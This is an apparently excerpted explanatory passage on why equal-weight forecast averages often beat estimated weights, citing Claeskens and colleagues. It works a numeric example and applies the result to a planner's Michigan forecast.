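Plain averages of forecasts often beat averages that use estimated weights, which has long puzzled researchers. Claeskens and colleagues explain that an estimated weight is uncertain, which adds error to the combined forecast. In the simplest case, where the weight is independent of the two forecasts being combined, the extra error is the variance of the weight multiplied by the variance of the difference between the forecasts.

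In the customer service example, assuming uncorrelated errors, the best weights would give a mean squared error of 44 and equal weights would give 52. The variance of the difference between the forecasts is 63 + 145 = 208. An estimated weight therefore does worse than equal weights once its variance exceeds 8 / 208, or about 0.04, which is a typical error of about 0.2. Two cases are too few to estimate the weight that precisely.

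A planner with only a few past cases should therefore give the corrected plan and the baseline equal weight. That lowers the Michigan forecast from 6% to 5%. Leaving out the officials who did not know changes the forecast much more. Asking the police departments themselves would improve the forecast far more than refining the weights.
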